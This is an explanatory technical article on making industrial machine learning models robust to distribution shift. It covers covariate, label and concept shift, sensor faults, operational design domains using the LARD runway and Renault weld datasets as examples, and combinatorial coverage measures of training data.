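# Making industrial machine learning models robust to distribution shift and disturbed data

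## How data in use comes to differ from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is nearly the norm in industry, where lamps age, sensors drift, suppliers change alloys, and a model built on one machine is used on another. A model that scored very well in testing can then make several times as many errors on the shop floor, often with no error message.

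A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph of a casting, with the correct output y, or label, such as "defective" or "sound". A program repeatedly runs the function on the inputs, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The trained function relies on whatever regularities in the examples helped reduce the error, not on a definition of a scratch, and some of those regularities are accidents of how the pictures were collected. In *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026), a study of milling-tool recognition, a network trained on catalogue photographs relied on colours that the factory line does not reproduce. Converting the images to grayscale raised the score by 0.22, the largest gain from any change, but accuracy in the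 field was still only about 0.56.

Industrial models come in a few main kinds. Visual inspection models check photographs of products for defects. Some train on labelled defects, while anomaly detectors train on normal products and flag departures from them. Forecasting models use a series of sensor readings to predict the next values, or a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure. Fault diagnosis models identify faults from the vibration of a bearing or gearbox. Surrogate models train on the results of a slow physical simulation and approximate them in a fraction of the time. A surrogate may not use sensor data at all, in which case shift means a shape or load outside the range that the engineers simulated.

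### What a held-out score assumes

To find out how good a model is, engineers hold back some labelled examples, run the model on them after training and count the errors. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the assumption behind this practice. The quantity that matters is the true risk, the average error over every case the model will ever process:

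R_true = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, L is the penalty for a wrong output and E is the average over the real distribution of cases. Nobody can compute it. What engineers can compute is the empirical risk, the same average over n examples in hand:

R_emp = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

The empirical risk on held-out examples approaches the true risk as n grows, provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the future cases. If they don't, a bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the risk on the wrong distribution. Splitting one week's production at random makes the training and test sets alike, so a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform next month. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the book that gave the field its name, points out that textbook methods assume the training and test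 distributions match. Its opening example is a camera company that writes pattern recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for use on other makes.

A change in the mix of images can lower a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each kind of image stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that an inspection model is right on 99% of daytime images and 80% of night images. On a test set of 900 daytime and 100 night images, it makes 9 errors by day and 20 by night, so its accuracy is 97.1%. If the plant then runs the same model half by day and half by night, it makes 5 daytime errors and 100 night errors per 1,000 images, and its accuracy falls to 89.5%. The error rate rises from 2.9% to 10.5%, which is more than three and a half times as high.

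If d is the share of daytime images, accuracy is 0.99d + 0.80(1 − d), so it stays above 95% only while at least 79% of the images are taken during the day. Testing only on daytime images would have given 99% and would not have shown that accuracy is 80% at night.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of input and correct output occurs. It splits into two factors:

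P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, differs between training and use. This distribution can be written as P(x) P(y|x), where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y|x) how likely each output is for a given input. It can equally be written as P(y) P(x|y), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used the same name for different concepts and different names for the same concept, and proposed definitions based on which factor changes.

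Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The day and night example fits this definition, and difficult factory lighting roughly does too. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a defect detector that was sensitive to glare and shadow, which change the image of a panel but not whether the panel is scratched. The engineers added and moved lamps, then included images from the new lighting in the training set. The detector reached about 85% accuracy, with most of the remaining errors on a white version of the product, where backlit button icons looked like surface defects.

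Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a poor batch of metal raises the share of defective castings from 1% to 5%, but each kind of defect looks the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a casting with a given image is defective rise by a factor of about 5.2, the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, (5/95) / (1/99). An image that used to mean a 20% chance of a defect now means a 57% chance. P(y|x) therefore changes too, but anyone who knows the new defect rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic.

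Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the correct output for the same input has changed. It can happen overnight, for example when a customer tightens a tolerance. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a case from the inspection of used parts. The model had learned to associate certain surface irregularities with defects, but similar irregularities were still acceptable on a slightly worn cast component outside the training data.

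Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems in which the inputs cause the output, and label shift only for problems in which the output causes the inputs. This distinction is useful on a factory floor. A bearing fault causes the vibration, so a change in how often bearings fail is label shift. Furnace settings cause the properties of the steel, so a new range of settings is covariate shift.

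Data from real plants can show more than one kind of shift at once. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at Samsung Electronics, studies semiconductor production. Virtual metrology predicts a quality measurement, such as film thickness, from equipment sensors, because physical measurement is slow and covers only a sample of wafers. In the study's data, sensor levels rose gradually over time, and the measured quality values also rose from month to month. Choi and colleagues report covariate shift and label shift together, using "label shift" for any change in P(y), even if P(x|y) changes too. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) records the wider criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged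 shifts in which both P(x) and P(y|x) change to be rare and too hard to solve. That seems too pessimistic if a team can label new examples and retrain, but about right otherwise.

Engineers also cannot always tell the type of shift from the data. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. For example, if duller castings start to arrive, the cause may be a new, duller alloy, in which case the model's probabilities are still right. But if a defect that dulls the surface has become more common, the probabilities need correcting. To tell which has happened, someone has to inspect a sample or know what changed at the foundry.

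Shifts also differ in when they occur. Choi and colleagues attribute gradual drift to ageing equipment and abrupt shifts to maintenance, process adjustments and sensor calibration. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that mirror running equipment, adds recurring changes. Some shifts are present from the first day of use because the training examples were unrepresentative. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention remote sensors that malfunction at different rates, so some areas are overrepresented in the data.

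### A changed process or a faulty measurement

The definitions above treat x as a fact about the world, but a model receives only a record of that fact. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true value from the recorded one.

If a furnace's temperature reading rises from 200 to 205 degrees because the furnace is hotter, the steel may come out differently and the correct prediction may change. If the reading rises because the thermometer has started to read five degrees high, the steel and the correct prediction stay the same. The second case is a disturbance, meaning a change to the input, such as noise, blur, drift or missing values, that leaves the correct output unchanged. A sensor fault is a disturbance that arises in the measuring chain.

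A sensor fault can look like concept shift. Suppose a thermometer that used to be accurate now reads 5 degrees too high, so that a recorded value r of 205 comes from a furnace at 200 degrees. P(y|r) has changed, though P(y|x), where x is the true temperature, has not. Retraining on the new readings would fit the model to the faulty thermometer, and the model would be wrong again once someone replaced the thermometer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists sensor and software faults among the causes of covariate shift. That is reasonable for a slightly blurred camera image, but not for another item on the list, a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a recorded 100 then stands for a different temperature and calls for a different prediction.

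Leest and colleagues measured how misdiagnosing a shift affects estimates of a model's performance, using customer data from a music service rather than factory data. Their model predicted which subscribers would leave, and the task was to estimate its current F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) without new labels. In one simulation, users became less active. In another, a failed database operation wrote zeros into the activity columns for half the rows. Importance weighting, which reweights old labelled examples to match the new inputs, was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the records were faulty. Assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error on the faulty records, 0.09. A method built on the opposite assumption to importance weighting, that the records are faulty, was off by 0.05 on the faulty records and by 0.41 on the real change in behaviour.

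Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, divides the measuring chain for industrial sensors into the instrument and the data path between instrument and software. A failing instrument needs maintenance, while a corrupted data path needs repair and the readings that came through it should not be trusted. If the process itself has changed, the operators should handle it. Cameras also have data paths, and *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) notes that a new exposure policy, a colour-space mismatch or a hidden resize can alter the numbers that reach a model without any change to the application code.

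Klymenko writes the reading at time t as

r_t = D(h(x_t) + b_t + n_t)

where x_t is the true quantity, h the measurement function, b_t the instrument's bias, n_t random noise and D the data path. Let the data path be healthy and h pass the true value straight through, so that r_t = x_t + b_t + n_t. Now add a step of size a. It makes no difference to the sum whether the step goes into x_t or into b_t, so the readings have exactly the same distribution in both cases, and no test on that one sensor can do better than chance. The same holds for a slow drift in the instrument and a slow trend in the process.

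Information from outside the sensor, such as a physical limit, can help distinguish a real change in the process from an instrument fault. A pump can fill a tank only so fast, so a sudden large jump in the level reading must come from the instrument. In Klymenko's simulated tank, the method attributed 24% of detected bias steps to the instrument when the steps were twice the size of the noise, and at least 97% when they were five times the size. A second sensor that measures the rate of change also works, because a biased level reading will increasingly diverge from it.

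The benchmark supports the proof. Klymenko injected 2,942 events into simulated signals, and the method detected 96.3% of them. With one sensor, it correctly attributed 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the instrument and classified 176 as process changes. With the second sensor, it correctly attributed 198 of 213. The method's overall figures warrant more caution because Klymenko designed both the method and the benchmark. On recorded industrial signals with injected faults and a single sensor, detection fell to 80.8%, and correct attribution of detected events fell from 91.2% to 84.5%.

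Knowing that the process changed is not enough to decide what to do, because the change may be a failure or a normal switch in production. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with data from a simulated steel rolling mill. Switching to a product of a different thickness changes the readings, and a detector may report a failure when nothing is wrong. It is worse to mistake a failure for a normal change. A failing bearing also changes the readings, and a model that updates itself automatically can learn to treat them as normal. The paper's method leaves the final decision to a human operator, who gets plots of how much each sensor contributes to the model's output.

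### What robustness means

Robustness, in a workable sense, is how well a model keeps its performance under a specified change in its inputs. ISO/IEC's technical report *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines it more broadly, as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no engineer can test. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the term needs to specify what is robust and what it is robust to. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) likewise refer to specified changes in the input in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. The changes to specify come largely from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the model has to work.

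Whether a system is robust to a change in its data can depend on which of its outputs the plant needs. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) reports on a system that recognises which step of an assembly a worker is performing. It named the step correctly 93.26% of the time with the light on and 91.52% with the light off. But its recall, the share of the objects present that it detects, was 85.33% with the light on and dropped by roughly 20% with it off.

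A robust model is also not necessarily a good one. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) observes that a model that scores poorly on both training and test data still counts as robust, because its performance is consistent. A ratio such as degradation, the error on disturbed data divided by the error on clean data, therefore means little without the clean error. Predictions should stay stable when the data is disturbed, but when the process itself has changed, a prediction that stays the same may be wrong.

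Deliberate attacks on a model's inputs are a separate problem. Tamponi and colleagues describe them as precise, non-random changes constructed to mislead the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, none of which a drifting sensor has. Engineers can assess dust on a lens by how often it occurs and how much it lowers accuracy on average, because it isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses. An attacker looks for the pattern that does the most harm, however rare it would be in nature, so a model that copes well with dust and noise may still fail on it. The importance of this problem for a given plant depends on who can access the camera or the data on its way to the model.

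## Turning operating conditions into data requirements

For a camera on a production line, the operational design domain (ODD) might specify a range of brightness and the maximum tilt of a part. Engineers then collect data to cover these conditions, so a condition missing from the ODD will probably be missing from the training and test sets too.

The standards body SAE introduced the operational design domain (ODD) for road vehicles in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. There, the ODD covers conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and traffic. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept most of SAE's wording but applied it to a single machine learning component instead of the whole system. This ties the ODD directly to the data for that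 component.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe how engineers start with the conditions the whole aircraft must handle and allocate a part of them to each subsystem, component and model. The parameters cover the environment (such as air temperature), the operation (such as altitude) and the health of the system (such as whether the model must cope with a failed sensor). In the paper's example, a component used during take-off has to work up to Mach 0.4 and between −1,300 and 15,000 feet. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's operational design domain starts at 0 feet, and another part of the component has to handle airports below that. This documents the gap in the data so that a safety engineer can see it.

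*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that EASA's planned objectives require test data to cover the whole ODD, though EASA is still revising this guidance.

### From a landing approach to a set of images

The Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (LARD) is a public example of the full process of turning operating conditions into images. It is intended for a model that draws a box around the runway in images from a camera in the aircraft's nose. A second stage finds the runway's four corners, and conventional software uses them to compute the aircraft's position.

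Cappi and colleagues began with six parameters. Three specify the aircraft's orientation, and the other three specify its position relative to the aiming point, a marking 300 metres beyond the start of the runway.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, measured along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the line between aircraft and aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
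| Lateral path angle | Angle to the left or right of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Tilt of the wings | −10° to 10° |

These ranges define a cone of acceptable approaches. The team then added restrictions to suit the detector. An object detector can find runways, but it can't determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so the ODD includes only positions in the approach cone of only one runway. The runway must also be fully visible and have a "piano", the row of stripes near its start.

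The team also limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced the synthetic images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues require engineers to report such restrictions to the designers of the whole system, who may not want a landing aid limited to clear daylight, since pilots also land at night and in rain. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a second image source, which removed the need for this restriction.

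The model receives only pixels, so the next step is to translate the ODD into properties of images. For the geometry, this translation is exact. If X is the position of a runway corner in the world, its position p in the image is

p ~ K [R | t] X

Here R and t convert the position into coordinates centred on the camera, K projects it onto the image, and ~ means equality after dividing by the third coordinate. In a 1,024-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 7 pixels from 6 kilometres away and about 140 pixels from 280 metres. A range of distances in the ODD therefore corresponds to a range of runway sizes in the image.

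Weather has no such formula, so engineers who turn it into ranges of contrast and brightness have to justify their choice. Cappi and colleagues also sort the contents of an image by how much a detection should depend on them. The shape and main markings of the runway are essential. Tyre marks and the control tower help, but the model must be able to detect the runway without them. The colour of the surrounding land should not affect detection, so the dataset needs runways surrounded by grass, by snow and by dirt. Cars or a central divider are signs that the supposed runway is a highway.

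### What the checks of LARD found

Cappi and colleagues set four data quality requirements. Source suitability means that the source can supply data fit for the task. Completeness means that the dataset covers the operational design domain (ODD). Representativeness also requires each parameter to follow its specified distribution. For the LARD dataset, accuracy mainly concerns the labels.

The team did not check whether synthetic images were a suitable source. It used them because labelling enough real images would have cost too much, and it left a proper comparison between the two for future work. That is a serious omission, because good coverage of the approach cone is of little use if the images don't look like what a camera sees. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) show in *LARD 2.0* how much the source can matter. They trained the same type of detector separately on images from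 each of five sources. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources. All five sources are synthetic, so the comparison with real landings remains open.

To check completeness, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions and the airports. The training positions reached all parts of the cone, and the airports were spread around the world. But these plots do not show how many images fall outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, later tested each training image against the six ranges and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 (64%) lay inside. They removed the rest before training their own detector. They could not check weather or lighting in the same way, because LARD's metadata do not record them.

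To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test set represented the ODD faithfully and compared the training set with it. The boxes around the runways had similar sizes and shapes in both sets. Few boxes were large, which means there was little data from close to the runway. In the real images, the runway tended to sit slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. The comparison is fairly weak evidence of representativeness because the same generator produced the training images and the synthetic test images, so they would resemble each other even if neither resembled real traffic. The six parameters also have ranges but no stated distribution, so there is no independent reference for the comparison.

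The labels fared better because software generates them by projecting each runway's known corners onto the image, so nobody has to draw them. Cappi and colleagues considered the accuracy requirement met, but the labels' accuracy depends on the corner coordinates. When Bougacha and colleagues built LARD 2.0 from an open database of runway corners, they found the positions were usually a few metres off, enough to make a label unusable. They had to correct the coordinates separately for each image source.

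They also revised the ODD. Some of the original approaches were unrealistic, and the restriction to one runway excluded most of the market, because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The new version covers 260 airports and sets different roll limits by distance, from ±30° far out to ±10° over the last 2.5 kilometres. The new cone has a narrower lateral angle, now ±3°, but wider ranges for vertical angle, pitch and yaw, although Bougacha and colleagues describe it as tighter.

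Real conditions can fall outside an ODD, so LARD 2.0 adds a band around it in which some parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. One detector was trained only on runways inside the ODD, and a second was also trained on runways in the band. The first found 57% of the test runways in the band, and the second found 95%. The second also had the higher mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) when runways correctly found in the band counted as valid, at 0.69 against 0.65. It had the lower score, 0.63 against 0.70, under the strict ODD, where those same detections count as false alarms. If a plant's conditions may go a little past their limits, it seems worth collecting some data from beyond them.

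### A weld inspector that may decline to answer

The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* specifies a model that decides from a photograph whether a weld on a car body is good. Its ODD is much shorter than LARD's and describes the image directly:

- Luminosity lies between 60 and 140.
- Blur from the vibration of the line may vary.
- The weld may be rotated by up to 10° either way.
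- The part may be shifted by 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels.

All four are disturbances, since none of them turns a good weld into a bad one. They vary in quality as requirements. The specification gives luminosity in lumens, a unit for the output of a lamp, although the dataset records a value for each image. It sets no limit on blur, so the ODD includes images with any amount of it. The metadata include measured blur and luminosity for each image, but they list rotation and shift only as settings for synthetic images. An engineer would have to measure rotation and shift in the real photographs to find out how much of those two ranges they cover.

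The specification is stricter about errors, and requires that the model never classify a bad weld as good. The model may return "Unknown" when its confidence is low, and must do so when an image is outside the ODD. An operator reviews every weld classified as bad or unknown, so a defect gets through only if the model classifies a bad weld as good. The specification also aims for as many good welds as possible to pass without review, because a model that always returned "Unknown" would meet the error requirement but save no work.

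No finite test can prove "never". *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a set of guidelines by Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), gives a formula for what a test can establish. If a model gets a share q of n test cases wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate p satisfies

p ≤ q + √((2q/n) ln(1/δ)) + (2/n) ln(1/δ)

The Renault dataset has about 114,000 images, of which roughly 1,600 (1.4%) show bad welds. Suppose engineers kept all 1,600 for testing and the model missed none. With q = 0 and δ = 0.05, the formula still allows a miss rate of up to 0.37%, or about one bad weld in 270. Even this bound assumes that the test welds are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Elsewhere, the Renault specification requires engineers only to minimise missed defects, which is a workable requirement.

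The 2020 guidelines from Cappi and colleagues also set different requirements for training and test data. A test set used to estimate performance in operation should contain each condition in the proportion expected there. The training set can include a larger share of difficult, critical or informative cases. For the welds, a test of how much work the model saves should contain about 1.4% defects, and the training set perhaps far more.

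### Deriving the conditions from data

Both ODDs so far give each parameter its own range. Separate ranges can't express that the right landing speed depends on the weather, and experts may not know all such dependencies in advance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the values of the chosen parameters. The simplest region around a set of points is its convex hull, the shape that a tightly stretched skin would form. But the hull also encloses any hollow in the data, even where the combinations of values are impossible or dangerous.

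The algorithm places a smooth bump on each record instead:

1. Set aside a random part of the records for calibration, and merge near-duplicates among the rest. This leaves N records, called anchors.
2. Find the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour and take the median, d. The maximum width of a bump is d√(ln N), and isolated anchors get narrower bumps.
3. Score any condition x against anchor i with a_i(x) = exp(−½ Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)²/σ_ik²), where k runs over the parameters and σ_ik is the width of the bump in that direction. The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away.
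4. Combine the scores as a(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − a_i(x)). If two anchors give 0.5 and 0.4 and the others give 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
5. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores above a set limit, shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat until no such condition does.
6. Use the calibration records to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%. A condition is inside the ODD if its combined score reaches the threshold.

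Christensen and colleagues tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose ODDs they already knew. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical part, 385,925 for the horizontal part and a million test points for each. Over 99% of the points that the algorithm accepted were inside the ODD, whereas accepting every point would have given 79% and 74%. At the 10% threshold, however, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records did not cover large areas of the ODD. The test was also easier than the problem that motivated the method, because both known ODDs were plain lists of ranges, which an engineer can write down without an algorithm.

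A harder experiment excluded situations with under 300 feet of vertical separation and less than 8 seconds to the closest approach, which left a hole in the vertical data. The convex hull accepted 55% of new points from the hole, while the algorithm accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after it received examples from the hole as known exclusions. In artificial tests, the choice of threshold mattered. With 1,000 anchors in five dimensions and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the algorithm accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. With calibrated thresholds, it accepted at most 6.4% in a separate set of tests that included the same region. Standard density estimators often did slightly better on the two-dimensional shapes, so the main argument for the new method is its repeatability, since the order of the records doesn't affect the result.

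The derived region shows where a system has operated, which may not be where it is safe. It includes any dangerous condition in the records unless someone marks it, and it excludes valid conditions that never occurred. The promised limit on wrong exclusions also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, and Christensen and colleagues did not test the method under distribution shift. If engineers derive the ODD from a dataset, that dataset will almost automatically cover it. To find a coverage gap, they need a requirement from another source, such as the customer's order or the machine's rated limits.

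### Attributes that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that people list the attributes they can name, while a model may depend on others. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) describe turning an ODD into an "exhaustive list of attributes" to sample, but concede that a complex environment is often hard to reduce to a clear set of inputs. Dario and colleagues go further, arguing that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

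The 2020 guidelines from Cappi and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures in which every cat is indoors with a food bowl and every dog is outside on a green background. A specification that listed breeds, poses and lighting might not mention bowls, and a model could learn to detect bowls instead of cats. The milling-tool network that relied on catalogue colours had much the same problem.

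Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data. They lie inside every stated range but belong outside the ODD, as one more parameter would have shown. The stated ranges can also exclude normal operation. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, which would put them outside the ODD in the take-off example. If the designers meant to include such aircraft, they might not discover the omission until the system was in service.

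Longer lists of conditions help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 2020 guidelines include a table of conditions for recognising railway signals that goes as far as graffiti, pollen and flying tarpaulins. Even without obstructions and stray lights, the levels in this table multiply to about 4.7 million combinations. Many of these cannot occur, such as low sun in a tunnel, but the rest are still too many for a team to photograph.

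*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also criticises lists, but for omitting how often each condition occurs. It proposes attaching probabilities to an ontology, a structured description of the relevant things and their properties. Comparing those probabilities with the training data can expose hidden assumptions, for instance that nearly all the images come from the day shift. But the comparison covers only attributes already in the ontology. Christensen's method has the same limit, because it can find dependencies only between recorded parameters.

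A better reply is to examine the trained model. Cappi and colleagues propose using explainability methods, which estimate which parts or features of an image led to a decision, and comparing the results with the experts' lists. If a runway detector relies on the colour of nearby fields, the team should change the data or retrain. If it relies on an essential feature that the experts forgot, they should add that feature to their list. When the model mistakes a highway for a runway, the false alarm also helps the team see which features the specification should treat as warning signs. Cappi and colleagues did not try this on LARD, and explainability methods are sometimes wrong.

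Monitoring in use can catch some of what remains. Dario and colleagues point out that monitoring only the aircraft's position and orientation cannot detect fog or blur in the image. They therefore add a monitor that measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and flags images whose values are extreme compared with the training set. People chose these four properties too, but they are general enough to respond to some causes that nobody foresaw, though probably not to a misleading food bowl.

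The remaining remedy is iteration, which Cappi and colleagues build into the process. When tests show too few images of some airport or orientation, the team goes back to the data and, if necessary, to the ODD. LARD's history is decent evidence that this works, because later users found the images outside the cone, the unrealistic approaches and the missing multi-runway airports. However, iteration is slow and depends on someone noticing an error. A test set built from the same list of attributes as the training set will tend to have the same gaps, so the most informative tests use data chosen without that list, such as a week of unselected images from the line. The objection therefore rules out any claim that a dataset is complete in general, but it is a poor reason to do without an ODD, because a team without one would miss the same unnamed attributes and probably some of the obvious ones.

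## Measuring what a dataset lacks

Once a team has written down its ODD, it can count how many of the listed conditions, and combinations of them, appear in its dataset. Suppose a plant photographs steel sheets under three lighting states (daylight, lamps, and both together), in two steel grades (A and B), with two cameras (1 and 2). These conditions form 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 full combinations and 16 pairs (6 of lighting with grade, 6 of lighting with camera, and 4 of grade with camera).

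Suppose that grade A always runs past camera 1, under either daylight or lamps, and grade B always runs past camera 2, under daylight and lamps together. The dataset contains all three lighting states, both grades and both cameras, so checking one condition at a time would reveal no gaps. But it contains only 8 of the 16 possible pairs of values from different conditions. It has no photographs of grade A from camera 2, for example, and collecting more under the same schedule would not add any. If camera 2 gives slightly bluer images, a model could learn to tell the grades apart by the camera's tint instead of the steel's appearance.

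The missing pairs are coverage gaps, meaning required conditions or combinations with too little or no data. Six photographs can cover all 16 pairs. A is photographed with camera 1 and B with camera 2, first under daylight and then under daylight and lamps together. The cameras are then swapped for the last two photographs, which are taken under lamps alone.

### Counting combinations

A t-way combination fixes the values of t conditions, so a pair is a two-way combination. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

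CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

where D_t is the set of t-way combinations that occur in D and U_t is the set of all valid ones. For the steel plant, CC_1 is 7/7, CC_2 is 8/16 and CC_3 is 3/12. Engineers have to divide continuous quantities such as brightness into bins before they can count anything.

Counting pairs keeps the numbers manageable, since ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs. Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that a covering array is a list of cases that contains every t-way combination at least once, and that its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

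Testing stops at small t because interactions between two, three or four components account for most faults in conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026) describes this as an assumption of the method, and it may not carry over to neural networks. *M³-Test* (2026) tested combined disturbances on models that answer questions about images. Fewer than 1% of the combined tests failed, yet a quarter of the requests that had passed every test with one disturbance failed under some combination. The failures were concentrated on particular requests and combinations, which an average over all the tests hides. If, for example, each request met 100 combinations and a quarter of the requests failed on just one, the overall failure rate would be 0.25%.

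Coverage also gives every missing combination the same weight. In Lanus and Freeman's example, a dataset describes four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) by hair, live birth and habitat, and contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values. The missing pairs are ocean animals that do not bear live young, which include most fish, and hairy animals that do not bear live young, which include the platypus and very little else. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which gaps matter.

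To compare two datasets, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), a group that included Richard Kuhn of NIST, defined set-difference coverage. With S as the training data and T as data from the place of use,

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

The set difference is the share of the combinations in T that never occur in S. If the steel plant starts running grade A past camera 2 in daylight, the new images contain three pairs of conditions, and two of them (daylight with camera 2, and grade A with camera 2) are new. The set difference is therefore 0.67, even though each individual condition is familiar. Calculating it doesn't require a list of all valid combinations, which helps when nobody knows which ones can occur.

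### How well gaps predict errors

The most quoted evidence comes from satellite images. In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to decide whether a small image contains an aeroplane, using 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. They described each image by 12 numbers, the mean and variance of six colour properties, and divided the range of each number into three bins. Combining each bin with the two labels gives 72 pairs. The southern set contained 60 of these pairs and the northern set 67, although the southern set had almost twice as many images.

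Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12%) were missing from the southern set, while only one of the 60 southern pairs (2%) was missing from the northern set. A network trained on southern images scored 98% on southern images and 92.19% on northern ones. A network trained on northern images showed no drop on southern ones. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues write in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that this result could have been predicted from the set difference. They may be right, but Ahamed and colleagues chose the southern set for training because they had already seen the drop. Results from only two datasets, even when tested in both directions, are also weak evidence.

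In a second, more useful experiment in the same paper, Ahamed and colleagues added 395 northern images with four-way combinations that the training set lacked, and accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96.47%. Adding 395 random northern images raised it to 94.90%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the targeted images were probably hard ones, and moving them into training also took them out of the test. For that alone to explain the difference, the network trained with random additions would have to get about 47% of the targeted images wrong, against 5% of its test images overall. Such a high error rate seems unlikely, though the removal of hard images from the test may explain part of the difference.

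In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it belongs to a group of digits with a closed loop, the amount of ink, and a region on a map produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They counted an individual image as covered if all six pairs of its factor values had occurred in training.

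| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Both groups in each row have the same rotation, so the comparison is decent evidence that new pairs indicate harder images. However, familiar pairs do not seem to make an image easy, since the network got more than half of the covered images wrong at 45°.

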